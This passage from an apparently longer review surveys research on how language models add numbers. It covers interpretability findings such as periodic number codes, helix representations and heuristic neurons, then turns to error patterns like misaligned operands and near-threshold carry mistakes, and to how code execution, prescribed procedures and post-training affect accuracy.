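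Researchers converted the output of each layer into scores for all possible answers. Some layers gave higher scores to every number near the right one. Others gave higher scores to every number with the right remainder, such as all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. These scores rise and fall in waves along the number line, which a Fourier transform can separate by period. A wave with a period of 10 identifies the last digit, while a wave with a period of several hundred indicates only the answer's rough size.

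The researchers then removed either the long waves or the short ones, with periods of about 10 or less, from different parts of the network:

| Waves removed | Accuracy, removed from attention | Removed from feed-forward layers | Removed from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The feed-forward layers mostly supply the answer's rough size, and attention supplies much of the exact remainder. The model's errors are consistent with this division. Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

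The short waves seem to come from pretraining. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on the same sums reached 94.4% accuracy but showed no sign of them, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch. When the researchers gave it the number vectors of a pretrained model and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. So the number vectors can determine whether a network learns to add accurately from the same sums. This doesn't directly explain how pretraining helped T5 in 2021, because each operand digit was a separate token in that experiment.

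Anthropic's 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar combination, in which one path estimates the answer's size and a parallel path computes its last digit. Quirke and colleagues describe these circuits as a mix of lookup tables and magnitude estimates, and contrast them with the complete carrying procedure in their own small networks.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tried to describe the whole calculation in three pretrained models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The operands ranged from 0 to 99, and every operand and answer was one token. They modelled the activation for a number a as a combination of nine quantities:

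$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first quantity moves along a line as a increases, and the other eight move around four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the structure is called a generalized helix.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* tested whether GPT-J uses the helix representation of numbers by replacing one operand's activation with the helix version of another number. This raised the model's score for the answer matching the new number by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the new number's complete activation and 6.1 for a general-purpose summary of the same size as the helix. The helix's nine quantities therefore contain most of the information GPT-J uses about an operand.

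On this account, the model adds numbers by adding their angles on each circle, which is how FoNE's hand-made number vectors were meant to be used. To add 36 and 47, it would add 216° and 252° on the circle with period 10. The total is 468°, or 108° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position for a last digit of 3. The circle with period 100 gives 83 in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this process through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two operands' helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

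The step that combines the two helices is still unexplained. The model could use an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that calculation in the network. They also found that the sum's helix had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. So they have good evidence for how these models represent the operands and the answer, but they partly infer the rotation from its inputs and outputs.

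### Many simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They tested Llama 3 8B on problems whose operands and answers were single tokens no larger than 1,000, and found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late feed-forward layer, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic.

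The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron in Llama 3 8B was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180. On 226 − 68 = 158, it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range, including the correct one. Other neurons responded to an even operand or to an answer that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Many neurons raise the correct number's score, and none determines the answer alone. The researchers called this collection of neurons a "bag of heuristics".

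Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. Some accuracy should remain if several patterns support each answer. Removing neurons for all the patterns that a problem fitted lowered accuracy much further. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

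Nikankin and colleagues also found that when the model answers wrongly, its neurons give the correct answer less total support. For example, a neuron that should respond to even operands may fail to respond to a particular even number. Contrary to their expectation, the problems the model got wrong fit slightly more patterns than those it got right. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. They add that models with single-digit tokens might work differently, because the methods people use depend on splitting a number into digits.

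### The order of events across layers

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used probes to find which of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct contain readable information about an addition problem. Most of the tests used three-digit numbers, which this model represents as one token each. By about layer 14, a probe could tell apart problems of the forms a + b, b + a and a + a. Probes for carries and for the sum were nearly perfect by layer 19, and probes for the individual digits of the answer became reliable at around layer 28. The correct answer first became the model's top choice between layers 23 and 31.

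Yan interprets this as the model recognizing the problem, calculating, forming the digits and then writing the answer. The order may partly reflect how hard the probes were to train. Each sum probe had to distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. It had 400 examples of each sum, while the digit probes had 1,000 problems altogether. The sum probe's success at layer 19 therefore suggests that the last digit could already be decoded there, long before the digit probe could detect it.

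Yan also acknowledges that the study shows only correlations. This matters most for carries because the operands determine them, so a probe may be able to compute a carry from other information even if the model never uses it as a separate step.

### When periodic codes appear

*Convergent Evolution*, a paper from April 2026, reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model it examined. The same peaks appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. No model produced that count, so the peaks alone can't show that a model has learned anything about remainders.

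A stricter test is whether a probe can read a number's remainder from its vector. The researchers trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and scored the probes from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. For the last digit, probes scored 85 on a transformer and about 0 on an LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, although the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10. A peak means that the vectors of numbers with the same last digit have something in common on average, but these vectors can still vary so much that they overlap with all the others.

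Readable codes seem to help models learn addition. In one version of the training text, the researchers replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often each number occurred. A model trained on this text still had the peaks, but probes could no longer read remainders from it. When the researchers fine-tuned it on six-digit and nine-digit sums, it learned more slowly than a model trained on the original text. The replacement also removed everything else that text shows about numbers, so the codes may not account for the whole difference.

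The written form also matters when a model learns only addition. The small models trained on six-digit sums had readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10 with three-digit tokens, but none when most numbers were a single token. The researchers attribute the difference to the form of the answer. With three-digit tokens, 802 + 529 = 1331 leaves 331 in its column and carries a 1 to the next, so each token of the answer is a remainder after division by 1,000. That remainder also determines the remainders for 2, 5 and 10. If the whole answer is one token, the model doesn't have to reduce it this way and has no particular reason to learn remainders. Numbers in base 15 led to readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15, while base 16 led to none. The researchers' explanation is that 10 has the factors 2 and 5, which share no divisor above 1 and so split the problem into two smaller ones, while 16 has no such pair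 of factors.

However, a model can add short numbers without these codes. In a test with three-digit sums and single-token numbers, probes for remainders stayed near chance, but the model still learned to solve new sums in one of the training runs.

### How far the accounts agree

The heuristics and the helix found in pretrained models may largely be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 follows a simple rule, and its activity is also a wave with a period of 10. One that responds to results between 150 and 180 contributes to a rough estimate of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the important neurons of GPT-J as combinations of waves and straight lines. When they replaced the real neurons with the modelled ones, GPT-J kept about three-quarters of its performance.

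The remaining disagreement is over whether this counts as an algorithm, which Kantamneni and Tegmark claim and Nikankin and colleagues deny. Short sums can't settle the question, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and a large enough set of overlapping rules could get them all right. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of these sums right, but GPT-J got only 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%, so whatever method those two use is unreliable even on short sums.

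A more important difference between the small networks and the pretrained models is that the small networks have to carry. A network that writes one digit at a time needs the carry from other columns, whereas a model that writes 825 as one token can work it out from its approximate size and last digit. We can therefore learn little from most of the findings about pretrained models about 20-digit sums, where the model also has to line up tokens and pass carries between them. GPT-3.5's remaining errors in the comma test seemed to come mostly from carries between tokens, which suggests that adding within a token and carrying between tokens are separate skills.

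Some evidence suggests that pretrained models can combine the tokens of a longer number. *Convergent Evolution* tested numbers of up to six digits in GPT-2, whose tokenizer splits them at irregular places. A probe on the activations at a number's last token could identify the number's last three digits almost perfectly, even though that token often holds only one or two of them. This shows that the model gathers digits from neighbouring tokens, but not that it can match them with the digits of another long number.

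None of these studies examines the internals of a pretrained model fine-tuned with position tokens, so the mechanism behind the 2021 result can still only be inferred. In small models with coupled positions, attention heads attend to digits of equal place value, but those models were trained from scratch and received the places through their position encoding. The T5 model that added 60-digit numbers but failed on shorter ones would be a good subject for such a study. Swapping two labels in its input, or patching the activations at those labels, could show whether the model locates each digit by its label or by its usual position in a 60-digit sum.

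## Addition errors in large general-purpose models

Most of the networks examined so far learned little besides arithmetic. A general-purpose model learns addition among many other skills, usually without position tokens or coupled positions. But it can write out long reasoning or run a program before answering, so its accuracy depends on how much of this work it does as well as on the form of the numbers.

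### Models of 2026

The latest results come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models without tools on 544 elementary questions of many kinds, in groups of four close variants. Its main score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 right answers in total. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would score only about 61%.

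The table gives this score for the 40 groups on mathematics and rule-following, with each model at its highest reasoning setting and at a low one:

| Model | Highest setting | Low setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 77.7% |

More reasoning helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Gemini 3.6 Flash's score fell from 69.6% to 2.2% with its reasoning switched off. However, only three of the 40 groups test basic arithmetic, and on those the highest reasoning setting beat the low one by an average of 19.6 points across the 18 models. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these models are probably more reliable on ordinary sums than on these questions.

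Ni tested slightly older models on 44 combinations of number task and notation. On the longer numbers, extended reasoning raised Gemini 3's exact-match accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0%. On the shorter ones, it lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4% and used about 21 times as many tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% on the shorter numbers and 40.2% on the longer ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.2% and 50.0%.

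In June 2026, an update to *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal multiplication test, reported perfect scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Each model answered seven problems five times, and the hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model was marked correct on that problem in May 2025, but JavaScript had rounded the expected answer used in that run, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong.

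None of these results isolates the addition of numbers with dozens of digits. *AI-rithmetic*, which a group at Google published in February 2026, is the most detailed study of this task. Its figures describe only the models it tested, which were released in 2024 and 2025.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

For each length from 1 to 100 digits, Bie and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random numbers, both of that length. They asked each model to write only the sum. Rewording the prompt did not make the models much more accurate.

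The marking was generous, ignoring commas and accepting the right sum anywhere in the response, even if the model later gave a different one. Still, every model that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, and models sometimes did better at a longer length than at a shorter one.

The researchers then looked for answers consistent with either of two mistakes, a misaligned operand or a wrong carry in a borderline column:

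| Model | Share of errors that fit one of the two |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were wrong carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some models also produced "runaway answers", which are at least 50% longer than the correct sum and occasionally thousands of digits long.

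### Shifted operands

The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. A model that shifts the second number one place to the left computes 555555 + 1234560 = 1790115. Shifting the first number gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006.

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum of this kind, with a shift of up to ten places either way. They did not require the rest to match, because a model that makes one mistake tends to make more. Six random digits would match one of the 20 possible shifted sums only about 0.002% of the time, so very few of these matches can be accidental. But the test misses misalignments in very short answers and in answers where the model makes another mistake within the first six digits.

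Every model except GPT-5 nearly always shifted the first number to the left, as if it were the longer of the two. Bie and colleagues suggest that this comes from the habit of writing the longer number first. The two numbers in this test always had the same length, so relying on that habit would have caused an error every time.

The shift was usually one full token, which suggests that the tokenizer causes it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, which read one digit per token, typically shifted a number by one place. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which read up to three digits per token, most often shifted it by three.

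GPT-5's tokens also hold up to three digits, and the model was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers from the left, so a 30-digit number becomes ten full tokens, while a 31-digit number becomes ten full tokens and an eleventh with one digit. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell with a period of three digits, but those of the models with single-digit tokens did not.

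A shorter token at the end of each operand is a more likely cause of this pattern than the weakness that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5. That model failed when the answer was longer than the operands. This happens in about 60% of random sums of two equally long numbers, whatever their length, so it doesn't explain the pattern.

The models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so the evidence doesn't show that three-digit tokens cause misalignment in general. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help with alignment, and that mixing tokens of different lengths removes some of the benefit. A 99-digit number takes 33 three-digit tokens but 99 single-digit ones, so longer tokens leave fewer places to lose count. The models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer.

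### Carries close to the threshold

The other common mistake is what Bie and colleagues call a close carry error. The model carries when a column totals 9, or fails to carry when it totals 10. The total includes any carry from the right:

| Sum | Correct answer | Close carry error | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 19 | 29 | 3 followed by any digit | The units total 9, but the model carries |
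| 11 + 19 | 30 | 2 followed by any digit | The units total 10, but the model does not carry |
| 445 + 555 | 1000 | 900 | The hundreds total 10, but the model does not carry |

The researchers classified each answer by its first wrong digit from the left, since models write in that direction. An answer received the label if that digit was one too high next to a column totaling 9, or one too low next to a column totaling 10. Only about 2% of answers would qualify if first wrong digits were random, so the label is informative even though it ignores the rest of the answer.

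These errors are usually small. For numbers of 40 to 80 digits, most models' wrong answers fell into two groups. One group was a few edits away from the correct sum and contained many of the close carry errors. The other was much further away and contained many of the misalignments.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, describe a possible explanation from Wen and colleagues, who call it noisy quantisation. For each digit of the answer, it defines a carry potential from the columns to the right:

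$$\Phi = \frac{s_1}{10} + \frac{s_2}{100} + \frac{s_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here s₁ is the sum of the digits in the nearest column, s₂ the sum in the next one, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the thousands digit, Φ is 0.999 in 444 + 555, which gives no carry, and exactly 1 in 445 + 555, which gives a carry of 1. If a model has only a noisy estimate of Φ, the noise can move the estimate across a whole number and make the digit wrong by one.

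This fits the close carry errors well. If a column totals 9, Φ is at least 0.9 but below 1, and if it totals 10, Φ is at least 1 but below 1.1. Close carries are therefore the cases where Φ is within 0.1 of the boundary. *The Shape of Addition* also found that carry errors were concentrated near such boundaries, while errors in the column sums themselves showed much less of a pattern.

The noisy quantisation account does not carry over to multiplication. Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models on 16,991 products. For two-digit factors, the noisy quantisation curve fitted the errors of Qwen3.5-2B worse than a flat line did. When that model wrote the wrong tens digit, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Two other Qwen models showed this pattern less strongly, and the Llama and Gemma models did not show it. Bolton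 and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, but they have not examined the model's internals.

### A fixed chance of error

Bie and colleagues also asked whether each close carry is a separate risk. Suppose a model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

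$$(1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.02 and n = 15, accuracy is 0.98^15, or about 74%. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum typically has 15 of them. A 100-digit sum would have about 20, and accuracy would fall to 67%.

To test this, the researchers used only sums with exactly 15 close carries where the model was either right or made a close carry error. They set p for each model to match its overall accuracy on these sums, so only the position of the first error can test the formula. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first error is p(1 − p)^i, which declines slowly from left to right. With p = 0.02, the chance that the first error occurs at the first close carry is 2%, and the chance that it occurs at the fifteenth is 1.5%.

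Gemma 3 27B followed this prediction closely. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits, where carries depend on few or no columns to their right. The formula also omits misalignment, so it can't predict the accuracy of a model such as GPT-5.

Raju and Netrapalli reject a similar formula in which every token of the answer has the same independent chance of error. They report that it did not fit their data well, and argue that errors within one answer are correlated because the same slightly wrong attention weights are used at every step. The two findings are compatible because Bie and colleagues counted only mistakes in borderline columns.

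### Code and prescribed steps

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, the only system whose accuracy did not fall far below 100% as the numbers grew. It usually wrote a short Python program and reported the result. Its mistakes came from not running a program or from copying the result wrongly. Running code removes the need to align digits and carry, but the model still has to copy two long numbers into the program and their sum out of it.

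A prescribed method can help without code. Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with reasoning switched on. Their error formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro's sums only when the prompt set out a fixed procedure, which had seven steps:

1. Split each number into a list of digits.
2. Reverse both lists.
3. Pair up the digits.
4. Add each pair.
5. Carry from left to right along the reversed list.
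6. Reverse the result.
7. Join the digits into a number.

The prompt avoided the word "addition" to make the models less likely to fall back on methods they had already learned, and it required them to write out every step. The idea that Gemini 2.5 Pro otherwise switches between methods at different lengths is inferred only from its scores, because the researchers did not observe its methods directly.

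The procedure also seems to have made the other two models more accurate. According to the curves Raju and Netrapalli fitted, accuracy on 20-digit numbers would rise from about 49% to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from about 45% to 95% for DeepSeek R1. Both models could already reason in the ordinary test, so the gain came from being told which steps to write. Reversing and pairing the digits also puts digits with the same place value side by side, so the model aligns the numbers once, in writing, before it adds anything.

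All three models did worse on binary addition than on decimal addition, even though binary has only four pairs of digits to learn. Raju and Netrapalli attribute errors on such tasks to attention on irrelevant tokens, and a long string of zeros and ones contains many tokens that look alike. Unfamiliarity with binary could also be responsible.

### Carries in written reasoning

Testing commercial models does not reveal which stage of training makes written reasoning useful. Niall Dalton examined this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026), using Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from several stages. Post-training is the training that follows general text prediction. For this model it consisted of fine-tuning on example responses, then training on preferred responses, and finally reinforcement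 learning that rewards answers a program verifies as correct.

Dalton gave each version 384 sums of two, four or six digits. The table shows accuracy on the sums where a version finished its response both with and without written reasoning:

| Last completed stage | Answer only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Example responses | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Preferred responses | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.9% | 93.1% |

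Only the gain in the last row is statistically significant. The rows are hard to compare because the final version often failed to stop writing. It finished both responses for 63 of the 128 six-digit sums, compared with 127 for the first version, so easy sums make up a larger share of the sums it was scored on. On the 290 sums that both versions finished, reasoning added 6.2 points for the final version and 2.4 for the first, a difference that could be due to chance.

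Dalton got clearer evidence by having one version give the final answer from reasoning that another version had written. All three versions did better with reasoning from the final version, and they did about equally well when given the same reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved the model's written reasoning more than its ability to use that reasoning, although a version that receives a finished calculation may only be copying the result.

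Probes detected carries about equally well in the activations of the first and final versions. Attempts to change a carry inside the model mostly failed. Dalton copied activations between pairs of sums with opposite carries, and in 64 attempts the model never produced the answer that the new carry implied. A more flexible method succeeded in 1.6% of cases for the first version and 12.5% for the final one.

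The written carries had a more visible effect. Dalton prevented the model from attending to a sentence that used a carry, such as one adding 2 + 4 + 1 in the hundreds. This disrupted the calculation little more than hiding a random sentence. Hiding the preceding sentence as well, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the final version significantly more than hiding two random sentences. The model could apparently recover a carry from either sentence. With both hidden, it also got other digits wrong and sometimes failed to finish, so the missing carry can't account for the whole effect.

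The three versions got 97% to 100% of sums right when a carry passed through every column, but only 66% to 74% when the digits suggested a long carry chain that did not occur. Having seen the sums in training probably doesn't explain the success on long chains. Of the four-digit and six-digit sums, only 9999 + 1 appeared in the public post-training data, although the search did not cover the pretraining text. A model that carries whenever a sum contains a row of large digits would show the same difference in accuracy.

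Dalton also changed the form of the numbers, in one test by putting a vertical bar between the digits of the question and in another by asking for the answer in reversed order:

| Last completed stage | Ordinary form | Bars between digits | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses | 81.6% | 62.5% | 22.7% |
| Preferred responses | 78.7% | 67.5% | 43.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.9% | 56.3% | 56.9% |

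Both changes lowered accuracy in every version, although separating and reversing digits had helped many models that trained on those forms. The scores come from different sets of sums, but differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain drops of up to 59 points. Olmo 3 had to follow an unfamiliar notation from instructions alone.
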